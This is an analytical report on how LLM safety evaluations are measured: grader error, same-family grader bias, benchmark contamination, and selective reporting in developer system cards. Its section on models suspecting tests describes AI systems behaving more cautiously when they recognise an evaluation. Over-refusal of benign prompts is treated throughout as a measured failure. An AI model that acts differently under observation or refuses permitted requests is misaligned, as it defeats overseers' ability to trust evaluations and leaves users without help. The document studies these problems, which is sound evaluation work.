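System cards cover many thousands of responses, so developers mostly use automated graders to decide which responses are refusals and which are harmful. Even when two models answer the same prompts under the same settings, a grader that makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's can make two equally good models look different or hide a real improvement.

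### What each method gets wrong

The simplest graders search a response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" or "I can't help with that". AIMS grades its copy of Cui and colleagues' OR-Bench this way. A response to a benign prompt scores 1 if it contains no refusal phrase, and a response to a toxic prompt scores 1 if it contains at least one.

Such a rule gives the same result every time, which is useful for comparing generations, but it checks only the wording. A response that opens with an apology and then gives full instructions can pass as a refusal, while one that argues against a toxic prompt without declining it counts as unsafe. Safe completions can fail for the same reason. AIMS has kept the raw responses, so anyone can grade them again by another method.

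Other tests use classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to sort responses into safe and unsafe. The original HarmBench used one built on Llama-2-13B. HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models on shared tests, has a version of HarmBench that uses HELM's own safety classifier, according to AIMS, and leaves out the original's attack methods. If a new model fails less often on HELM's version than an older model did on the original, the cause could be the model, the missing attacks or the classifier. Running both classifiers on the same stored responses would show how much the choice of classifier changes the failure rate.

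Classifiers can also miss harm that a general language model would notice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared the classifier Llama Guard 4 with six language models on the same requests. Llama Guard rated 28.6% of the requests about violence, crime and similar topics as safe, while each language model rated at most 7.2% as safe. The comparison is a little unfair to Llama Guard, because the language models could also answer "dual-use".

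Anthropic and OpenAI now grade responses mainly with language models that follow a written rubric. These models can consider context, but small changes in their instructions can change the verdict. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the same small Llama model three differently worded sets of grading instructions and applied them to about 2.5 million responses. The three verdicts matched for 80.2% of the responses that complied with a request, 62.3% of the refusals and only 48.3% of the safe redirections. The grader saw the responses without the requests, which probably made its task harder, and a larger model might be more consistent. Still, developers increasingly train their models to redirect safely, so newer models may be harder to grade.

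Human reviewers are the standard for checking all these methods. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree about harm, partly because they apply different policies.

### Refusals are easier to grade than harm

Studies of graders usually report Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead when nearly all responses are safe, because graders will then often agree by chance. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests on violence and crime, for instance, the model Command-A's safety verdicts matched across languages 94.6% of the time, but a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa was only 0.37.

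Language models are good at recognising refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a language model's labels for whether a response complied or refused matched human labels in 95 of 100 cases (κ = 0.857). Al Hasan and Biswas had a Llama model and a Qwen model grade the same responses from 21 models, and the over-refusal rates measured by the two graders were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990).

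The two graders' rates of harmful compliance correlated only weakly (r = 0.356). On one test, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 0.11% of prompts according to the Llama grader and 1.12% according to the Qwen grader. The Llama grader measured a rise of only 0.08 percentage points over two generations, from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B. The difference between graders was therefore about 12 times the difference between generations. The graders disagreed mostly about responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

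*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared its main automated grader with human verdicts on 185 responses to harmful requests. The grader matched the human verdict on refusal for 182 responses and on harm for 178. Six of its seven mistakes on harm were false alarms. The reported kappas imply that people considered 15 of the responses unsafe, so the grader caught 14 of the 15 real violations and wrongly flagged 6 of the 170 safe responses, or 3.5%. That false-alarm rate is higher than the whole failure rate of most models in recent system cards.

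Comparing several automated graders can show whether a verdict depends on the choice of grader, but checking whether the graders are right requires human labels. A panel of such graders scores ODCV-Bench, a test of rule-breaking by AI agents. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o's harm labels agreed about as well with a human's (κ = 0.738) as with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.772) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.700).

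### Why the errors don't cancel

It might seem that a grader's mistakes wouldn't matter as long as the same grader scores both models. Let θ be the true share of responses that violate the policy, s the share of violations that the grader catches, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The observed violation rate is then

p = θs + (1 − θ)f

If s and f are the same for both models, the observed difference between them is (s − f) times the true difference. The observed difference is smaller than the true one, but the better model still gets the better score.

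But s and f depend on how a model writes, and new models write differently. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8's refusals were longer and more elaborate than Opus 4.7's, and some disclosed more than was needed to explain the decision. Anthropic also found Opus 5's responses longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. A longer response gives a grader more text to misread, but it also contains more that could be harmful, so testers can't dismiss the extra flags as errors.

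Graders also respond to style. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic or verbose phrasing can change the safety verdicts of language models used as graders. A new model that apologises less than the old one could therefore get a different score for the same advice.

### Do graders favour their own family?

Developers often use their own models as graders, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it a conflict of interest for a model family to grade the safety of its own members. The best evidence that models favour their own family comes from research outside safety. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families chose between pairs of answers to general questions.

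Awuni and colleagues tested whether graders favour their own model's answers by comparing how different graders judged the same answers. Qwen's answers got 7.6 points more support from the Qwen grader than from the other three graders. The equivalent figure was also 7.6 points for Yi, 3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis did not remove the effect. Measuring how much more often each grader picked its own model's answers than other models' answers made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, largely because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

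Bias towards a whole model family cancels in a comparison of two Claude models only if it is equally strong for both, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Awuni and colleagues found that graders could predict text from their own family more easily, and that accounting for this reduced the measured bias by 61%. A grader might therefore favour the generation whose writing is most like its own. The bias can also change when a developer replaces the grader. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own answers too high, while two older Claude models showed almost no such bias.

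Hiding the models' names does little to reduce bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers that included their own, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

The evidence from safety tests is more reassuring. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of graders failing models from their own family less often, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only grader. Judging whether a response breaks a rule probably depends less on taste than choosing the better of two answers. A preference of 3 to 8 points in pairwise choices can't be converted into an error in a violation rate, but a much smaller bias could matter when the violation rates of two generations differ by half a point. Having another company's model regrade a sample is an inexpensive check.

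### Correcting the observed rates

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. They can use the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose that an older model usually gives short refusals and a newer one gives long, safe answers. Both truly violate the policy 2% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of the violations. It wrongly flags 1% of the short refusals and 3% of the long answers:

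| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 2% | 2% |
| Real violations flagged | 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.80% | 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.80% |
| Safe responses flagged | 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.98% | 0.98 × 0.03 = 2.94% |
| Observed violation rate | 2.78% | 4.74% |
| Corrected rate | (0.0278 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 2% | (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 2% |

The newer model appears to violate the policy 70% more often, although the two models are equally safe. These error rates are realistic, since in the human audit of 185 responses the grader caught 93% of violations and wrongly flagged 3.5% of safe responses.

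The correction works only with separate error rates for each model. If the testers pooled the two models' responses, they would estimate a single false-alarm rate of about 2%. The formula would then give 0.9% for the older model and 3.1% for the newer one, a wider gap than before the correction.

This can even reverse a result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions and found a case in which using a shared correction gave high confidence that the wrong model was better. The graders in that study were far less accurate than the one in this example, so a reversal is less likely with a good grader, but it remains a risk when two models are nearly tied.

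The formula also fails when the grader flags no responses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that an observed rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate, because the grader may be missing violations. The same applies to Fable 5.1's 0% over-refusal rate, though graders spot refusals well enough that they are unlikely to have missed many.

### How many human labels it takes

To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample of each model's responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

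Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of responses that the grader scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and violating responses in the human-labelled sample. If the grader scores 10,000 responses from each model, achieving a 95% margin of error of one percentage point requires a random human-labelled sample of about 650 responses for the older model and 2,000 for the newer one. The newer model needs a larger sample because the grader's false-alarm rate is higher on its responses.

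But with 2,000 human labels, the testers could ignore the grader. Counting the violations in that sample would give the newer model's rate to within about 0.6 points, which is more precise than the corrected figure. The formula is more useful when the testers can reuse the error rates, for example to score the same model with the same grader on more prompts of the same kind.

For rare violations, it is more efficient to use the grader's flags to choose which responses people read. They could check every response the grader flagged, about 474 of the newer model's 10,000, and a random 1,000 of those it passed. The estimated violation rate is the number of confirmed violations plus the missed ones projected from the random sample, divided by 10,000. With about 1,470 labels, the margin would be roughly 0.4 points. The older model would need about 1,280 labels. Only about two of the 1,000 passed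 responses would be violations, so this estimate still depends heavily on a few cases.

### What changed when Anthropic replaced its grader

For the Opus 4.8 card in May 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6 as the grader for single requests. The card that Anthropic published earlier for Claude Mythos Preview gives scores for two of the same models under the old grader:

| Model | Harmful requests without a harmless response: old grader | New grader | Over-refusal: old grader | New grader |
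|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 2.77% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.47% | 1.82% | 0.41% | 0.40% |

Under the new grader, failures on harmful requests rose by about a quarter while over-refusal barely changed, as one would expect if refusals are easier to grade. Anthropic also made routine updates to the tests, so the new grader may not explain the whole increase.

An increase of a quarter can't account for much of the 17-fold rise in failures from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. A change in the prompts seems to have had a larger effect. Opus 4.6's failure rate doubled from 0.36% in its own card to 0.73% in the Mythos Preview card, which added a category on illegal drugs.

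If the new grader and then the June updates had each raised Opus 4.6's rate by a quarter, it would have been about 1.1% on the suite where Opus 5 failed on 3.66%. This estimate is rough, because a change of test doesn't always affect all models in the same proportion, but it suggests that a good part of the increase since Opus 4.6 is real. Requests about drugs may explain part of the increase. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of them, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6.

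### Mythos Preview's fall from 94% to 54%

The largest change in any score came in the simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. These are the shares in which each model responded appropriately throughout:

| Model | Mythos Preview card | Opus 4.8 card |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 94% (± 7%) | 54% (± 14%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76% (± 12%) | 70% (± 13%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 64% (± 14%) | not given |

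In its own card, Mythos Preview scored far better than the two earlier models. In the Opus 4.8 card, it scored below Sonnet 4.6, though that difference could be due to chance. The margins of error suggest that each score comes from only about 50 conversations, but chance can't explain Mythos Preview's 40-point fall between the two cards. Its score also fell 34 points more than Sonnet 4.6's, and the margin of error for that difference is only about 24 points.

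Anthropic had switched to a more persuasive simulated user and replaced the grader, Opus 4.1, with Opus 4.6, which it described as "slightly stricter". It had also recalibrated a small number of rubrics without saying which. The 94% also came from a recently revised grader. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had split the grader for these conversations into one for suicide and one for self-harm, to check more closely whether models referred users to crisis services and how they presented their own role.

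A change of system prompt probably isn't the explanation. The 54% is for the model without a system prompt, and Anthropic had said in an earlier article on protecting users' well-being that it ran its self-harm evaluations without one. The results in both cards also exclude external safeguards. The thinking setting could have changed, because the Opus 4.8 card averages results with and without thinking, while the Mythos Preview card doesn't give the setting for these conversations.

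There are some hints that the change in conversations mattered more than the change in grader. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Mythos Preview's harmless response rate was slightly higher under the new grader, Opus 4.6 (99.78%), than under the old one (99.58%), so the new grader was not generally harsher on its answers. In longer conversations about child safety, which also had the new simulated user, Mythos Preview fell from 98% to 88%, while Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 96% to 95%. Perhaps Mythos Preview was more likely to give in to a persistent user. But the new grader also scored those conversations, and a stricter grader has more chances to find a fault in a long exchange than in a single answer.

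Anthropic could settle the question by having each grader score both sets of stored conversations. If the new grader also gave the original conversations about 54%, the change in grader would explain the difference. If it gave them about 94%, the new simulated user would explain it. Until then, neither score is a sound basis for comparing Mythos Preview with a model from another card.

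## Checking whether the models had seen or recognised the test

A comparison can still be unfair if one of the models was trained on the test's prompts or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination and have studied it mostly in tests of knowledge and skill, where a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is.

To do well on the benign prompts in an over-refusal test, a contaminated model only has to have learned that prompts like these are safe, because the right response to each one is to answer it. Almost any assistant can explain how to kill a Python process, for example, so the only likely mistake on the XSTest prompt that asks this is to refuse.

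The stage of training at which a model encounters the test prompts probably matters too. Developers first train models to predict text from the web and other sources (pretraining), then train them to behave as assistants (post-training). A bare list of XSTest prompts in the pretraining data may have little effect on how a model responds to them. The effect could be much larger if the prompts appear with helpful answers in post-training, when the model is also learning what to refuse.

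### Copies, paraphrases and look-alikes

Training data can overlap with a test in three ways:

- Verbatim copies are the test's own prompts.
- Paraphrases make the same requests in other words, such as asking how to kill a Python program that has frozen.
- Look-alikes are new prompts built to the same recipe, such as a harmless question about how to execute a child process.

Training questions that resemble test questions are the hardest to judge, because training on them is also a sensible way to reduce over-refusal. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model played both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote harmless requests to look dangerous, and the defender earned a reward for answering them. Training this way could improve a model's XSTest score even if the developer never used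 XSTest. Users benefit if the model also stops refusing other kinds of harmless questions, but the score overstates the gain if the model improves only on puns and figures of speech.

Some researchers openly train on the public prompts. *Trust The Typical* (2026) split 5,000 safe OR-Bench prompts into 3,500 for training and 1,500 for testing methods of detecting harmful requests. This shows that the prompts are convenient training material, but it isn't evidence about whether commercial assistants were trained on them.

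### How a leak can imitate a Pareto improvement

Suppose that two models behave identically on prompts they haven't seen, and that 200 of a test's 250 benign prompts leaked into the newer model's training data:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 95% |
| Leaked benign prompts refused | 16 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Other benign prompts refused | 4 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
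| Over-refusal rate on the whole test | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| d′ | 3.05 | 3.79 |

On new prompts, the newer model would still refuse 8% of harmless requests, the same as the older model. But on the test prompts, it appears to refuse far fewer harmless requests without helping with more harmful ones, so d′ rises as if the model had become better at telling the two apart.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, ran an experiment that comes close to this. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then trained a second version of each model with XSTest's 250 safe prompts added to the data, and tested both versions on XSTest and on four other sets of benign prompts. Each cell gives the result without and then with the XSTest prompts in training:

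| Model | XSTest prompts answered | OR-Bench prompts answered | Three other benign sets, average answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73% → 75% | 72% → 69% | 79% → 80% | 72% → 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 74% | 34% → 53% | 85% → 86% | 95% → 95% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% → 84% | 59% → 59% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 91% |

Llama-3-8B is closest to the invented example. It answered 5 percentage points more of the XSTest prompts but, on average, no more of the others. The gain is only about 12 prompts, so chance may explain part of it. Its safety score also fell slightly, so training on benign prompts can change the harm rate. Lu and colleagues found that models treat harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful as very similar, which is why training them to refuse the first kind makes them refuse the second. Training them to answer the harmless ones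 could likewise make them answer harmful ones.

Qwen2.5-7B is a counterexample, because it improved more on OR-Bench, which it had not seen, than on XSTest. It seems to have learned something more general from the XSTest prompts. Training on a test's prompts also doesn't guarantee a high score, since Llama-3-8B still refused 16% of the prompts it had trained on.

Lu and colleagues propose a method that uses the same 250 prompts differently. Before the safety training, it moves the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless-looking prompts further apart. With this step, Llama-3-8B answered 85% of the OR-Bench prompts instead of 59%, and its safety score was 91%. Training on XSTest can therefore make a model much better at avoiding needless refusals, but the improvement has to be measured with other tests.

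### Recent evidence of leaks

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues studied how far public tests have leaked into pretraining. They examined four base models, which have had pretraining but no assistant training, on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the input. The researchers counted a leak only if the question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer all matched, ignoring capitals and spacing.

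| | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) leaked | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) leaked | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) leaked | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) leaked | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score, all 20 benchmarks | 85.17 | 80.01 | 77.95 | 79.86 |
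| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 68.55 | 75.03 | 76.48 | 78.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when its leaked items earn no credit. This correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them. A probe result of 0% doesn't prove that the training data contained no test items, since the probe detects only what a model writes out.

The 20 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, science or code, and none tests refusals of harmful or harmless requests. The probe would also be hard to apply to XSTest, because a model that sees one prompt in a pair of safe and slightly edited unsafe prompts could produce the other without having seen the test. WinoGrande has a similar problem because it consists of twin sentences that differ by one word. Each of the four models produced between 12.6% and 14.4% of its items, but Qin and colleagues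 don't count this as evidence of a leak, because a model that sees one twin can write the other.

Contamination can also differ between generations. Qin and colleagues repeated an earlier study of Terminal-Bench, a test in which AI agents carry out computer tasks and hidden checks grade the results. While working on 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden checks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden checks used. If the same thing happened with a refusal test, the newer model would have an advantage that rerunning the older model wouldn't remove.

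There is little direct evidence that prompts from over-refusal tests have leaked into training data. The experiment with added XSTest prompts shows how a deliberate leak can affect small models, but it does not show that one has occurred in any commercial assistant.

A very low refusal rate on XSTest isn't good evidence of a leak, because the test may just be easy. In *ORFuzz* (2025), Mistral-v0.3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 refused none of XSTest's safe prompts, and none of the five models tested refused the question about the Python process.

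A gap in refusal rates between two tests isn't good evidence either. Al Hasan and Biswas found that several models refused considerably more of XSTest's safe prompts than of OR-Bench's, which they attribute to how the two tests are built. OR-Bench's prompts are also less clearly safe. In *ORFuzz*, users classified about half of OR-Bench's supposedly benign prompts as toxic, so a model may refuse more of them than of XSTest's only because it classifies them as those users did.

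### Comparing old prompts with new ones

A leak should help a model more on the original prompts than on fresh ones. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turns this idea into a statistical test. It defines contamination by its effect, an inflated score that doesn't carry over to similar material, so the test needs no access to the training data.

The tester first chooses a reference test, which can be a rewording of the original, a set of new prompts of the same kind, or another test of the same ability. As in linking, the tester corrects for differences in difficulty by running other models on both tests. A curve, H, fitted to their results converts a score on the reference test into the expected score on the original. The estimated inflation is

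δ = S − H(S_ref)

where S is the suspect model's score on the original and S_ref is its score on the reference test. In the researchers' illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

The reference test determines which kind of leak the method can find. A model that has memorised exact wording does worse on paraphrases. But a model trained on paraphrases may do well on both versions, and only new prompts will reveal the leak. When Dekoninck and colleagues contaminated models on purpose, their method detected 89% of those that should have failed on reworded questions and 98% of those that should have failed on new ones. The best competing methods detected 85% and 71%, respectively.

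Those were tests of knowledge and reasoning, with many wrong answers to analyse, but refusals of benign prompts are much rarer. If a model refused none of 250 original prompts and 5 of 250 rewrites, that would be only moderate evidence of a leak. Even if originals and rewrites were equally likely to be refused, all five refusals would fall among the rewrites about 3% of the time. At the over-refusal rates in recent system cards, a test of this size would usually fail to detect a leak.

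The closest example with safety prompts covers only harmful requests. AIR-BENCH 2024 is a public set of such requests, and *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) regenerated all of them with language models. The researchers tested 14 models on both versions with the same grader, which gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive response and 0 for full compliance. On English prompts, the average score fell by 0.06 on the new version, but the change varied widely:

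| Model | 2024 prompts | Regenerated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The safety score rose by 0.10 from DeepSeek R1 to the newer V3.2 on the old prompts, but by only 0.04 on the new ones. Kimi K2 dropped from fourth place to ninth. One would expect both results if some models had trained on the 2024 prompts or similar ones.

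The new prompts may also be harder in a way that affects some models more than others. Half of the sample begins with an appeal to authority, a technique for getting around refusals, and a model could be vulnerable to it without having seen the old prompts. A better check would compare the old prompts with new ones that use no such technique. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both versions because filters outside the models blocked every request, so their scores can't be used to tell whether either model had seen the old prompts.

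*Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* (2026) found that the difficulty of rewritten safety tests varied with the language model that rewrote them, but the ranking of the tested models stayed stable. Comparing two generations on the same rewrites is therefore safer than reading much into how far one model's score drops between the original and rewritten tests.

### Looking for traces of the test inside a model

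Test designers can also mark their prompts before publishing them. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword each question while favouring words from a secret, constantly changing list. A model that trains on the reworded questions picks up a slight preference for the listed words, which anyone with the key to the list can test for. In experiments with models of a billion parameters, a leak that raised the score on a science test by 5 points gave a p-value of 0.001, meaning that a model that had not trained on the questions would show a trace at least this strong in about one test in a thousand.

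Watermarking can't help with the copies of XSTest and OR-Bench already online. Checking for a watermark also requires the model's weights or its owner's cooperation. The method may suit XSTest poorly, because XSTest's prompts are short and depend on particular words. If watermarking replaces "kill" with "stop", the question about the Python process no longer tests anything.

Other methods look for signs of memorisation, such as unusual confidence when a model reads or answers a question. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried ten of these methods on models that reason before answering. They trained a Qwen model on half of the questions in six benchmarks, then measured how well each method could tell those questions from the other half, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The best method averaged 89%, and several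 simpler ones averaged about 73%.

The detection methods became less accurate after a short period of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and earns rewards for good answers. The contaminated model kept more than half of its advantage from the leak, with an average score 8.8 points above a clean model's before this step and 5.0 points above it afterwards. When the researchers contaminated advanced reasoning models as the last step of training, most methods did little better than guessing.

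Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning, so finding no contamination with one of these methods is weak evidence that a model never saw the test. Comparing a model's behaviour on old and new prompts should be more reliable, because it doesn't depend on traces of memorisation.

### Testing on groups of paraphrases

A model may answer a question in one wording and refuse it in another, and an average over-refusal rate can hide this. To test for it, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025, *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*) took 2,000 benign prompts from OR-Bench and two similar sets and paraphrased each one, for a total of about 10,000 prompts. For each prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had answered and used the model's word representations and probabilities to score how strongly the decisions conflicted. The confusion rate is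 the share of refusals that scored at least 0.75.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 40.88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 2.45% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.40% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.29% | 41.30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 6.10% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused equally often, but Mistral's refusals were much less consistent. The newer Qwen model was stricter but more predictable than the older one, with more than twice the over-refusal rate and a lower confusion rate.

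The hundredfold gap between Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B is partly due to the cut-off. Their average conflict scores were 0.737 and 0.670, and the cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average. Anonto and colleagues also identified refusals by stock phrases, and their rule for accepting a paraphrase was loose enough to allow some changes of meaning.

The confusion rate doesn't separate public prompts from their new paraphrases, so it can't reveal a leak. But the same groups would allow a simple check. A tester could pair each of the 2,000 public prompts with one unpublished paraphrase and count the pairs in which a model refuses only one of the two. Here are some invented results:

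| Pairs in which the model refused | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public prompt | 38 | 12 |
| Only the paraphrase | 42 | 40 |

The newer model improved on the public prompts but hardly at all on the paraphrases, which suggests that the public prompts leaked into its training data. A general improvement would have improved the results on both sets. If the paraphrases were simply harder, the older model should show a similar gap between the two sets. The check fails if both models were trained on the public prompts, or if the newer one was also trained on the paraphrases.

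### Generating a fresh test each time

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue for replacing fixed tests with generated ones. They test a different kind of refusal, where a model should decline because the documents it was given don't support an answer. They start with answerable questions and introduce flaws, such as a contradiction or a missing fact, using 176 methods at three levels of severity. The model should still answer at the lowest level and decline at the other two, so the test measures both wrongly answering and wrongly declining.

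Of more than 30 models, the best declined for the right reason 73.0% of the time with a single document and 47.4% of the time with several. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have declined, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable questions. These figures don't apply to harmful requests, though the method could.

The researchers also show why making a fixed test larger doesn't cure contamination. Let ε be the error a tester can tolerate, n the number of prompts, and Δ the amount by which the fixed test has drifted from what it should measure. As long as Δ is smaller than ε, the probability of a larger error is at most

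2 exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²)

If leaks have not shifted the score, about 740 prompts are enough to keep the error within 5 percentage points 95% of the time. If leaks have shifted it by 3 points, meeting the same standard takes about 4,600 prompts. If they have shifted it by 5 points or more, no number of prompts is enough.

Fresh prompts remove this drift, but they bring back the problem of changing test suites. People also need to check the prompts. Although four language models had approved every item in RefusalBench, a human expert rejected about 7% of a sample from the single-document version and 12% of a sample from the other version. In an over-refusal test, such errors would include "benign" prompts that a careful assistant should refuse. Keeping the prompts secret until both models have been tested avoids some of these problems.

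### When a model suspects a test

A model can also recognise a test it has never seen, because test prompts often look artificial. In the card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported that the model seemed to show slightly more signs than Opus 4 of suspecting it was being evaluated. Anthropic called this concerning because it "might reduce the validity of our assessments". The signs came from long simulated conversations about extreme scenarios, and appeared only when there were clear clues that a person could also have spotted, so they are weak evidence about whether models recognise short, ordinary questions as tests.

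Even so, a small effect could matter when two generations' scores differ by a point or less. Suppose two models each refuse 95% of harmful requests in normal use and 100% when they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 10% of the test prompts and the newer one 30%, they will score 95.5% and 96.5%, although users would see no difference.

If a model reacts to signs that it is being tested, its over-refusal rate could rise or fall. A model that becomes more careful when a prompt looks like a test will refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, which will look like a trade-off. But if a model recognises the style of an over-refusal test, it may answer more of the harmless prompts while refusing more of the harmful ones, and the result will look like a Pareto improvement.

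Testers can search a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test and report rates with and without those responses, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently without mentioning it. Prompts taken from real conversations, like those OpenAI resamples before a release, should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

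## Checking which results the developer chose to report

The earlier checks all start from published figures. But a developer sees its results before deciding which to publish, and omitting a result can matter as much as measuring one badly.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, states that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and "achieves a Pareto improvement" in safely completing unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. The evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

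### What the GPT-6 Astra claim rests on

For harmful requests, OpenAI used its Production Benchmarks, the difficult prompts it had built around earlier models' failures. It tested Astra without external safeguards and compared it with the latest versions of older models. The metric is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the response nor the model's actions break OpenAI's policies. A flat refusal counts as a safe completion, so the rate doesn't show how often Astra gave a useful partial answer.

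The Pareto claim is based on one chart, which plots how often Astra, GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 handle harmful requests safely against how helpful they are on legitimate ones. The accompanying text doesn't give the figures for either measure or a margin of error. It also doesn't explain where the legitimate requests came from, how many there were or how the grader scored helpfulness. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or to attach "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". If the helpfulness score penalizes such caveats, a model could raise its score by adding fewer of them, without refusing less often.

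The text also doesn't mention running any model at more than one setting. The chart can therefore support at most the claim that Astra's operating point dominates the older ones, not that Astra would do better at every level of caution.

*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside review, accepted the claim but noted that gore was the only category of difficult prompts that Astra had not saturated. If the chart uses the same prompts, there was little room left to improve on harmful requests outside that category.

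### The biology results

Biology is the only subject for which the card's tables give a rate of needless refusals. Here are the results for the models without external safeguards. The last column is d′ for severe and benign requests, again treating every safe response as a refusal:

| Model | Unsafe responses, severe requests | Unsafe responses, dual-use requests | Benign requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
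| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 4.89 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.4% | 7.4% | 1.1% | 3.90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.90 |

Astra beats GPT-5.5 on every measure. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave far fewer unsafe responses but refused twice as many benign requests. OpenAI acknowledges "a slight regression in overrefusals" beside the table but doesn't mention it in the overview.

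Astra still seems to be much better than Sol at telling severe requests from benign ones. By this estimate, if OpenAI had raised Astra's refusal threshold until the model refused only 1.1% of benign requests, as Sol did, Astra would have handled about 99.5% of severe requests safely, compared with Sol's 94.3%. So OpenAI could probably have released a version that did better than Sol on both rates, but it chose extra caution instead. The estimate is rough, and the gain in d′ is much smaller for dual-use requests (from 3.64 to 3.90).

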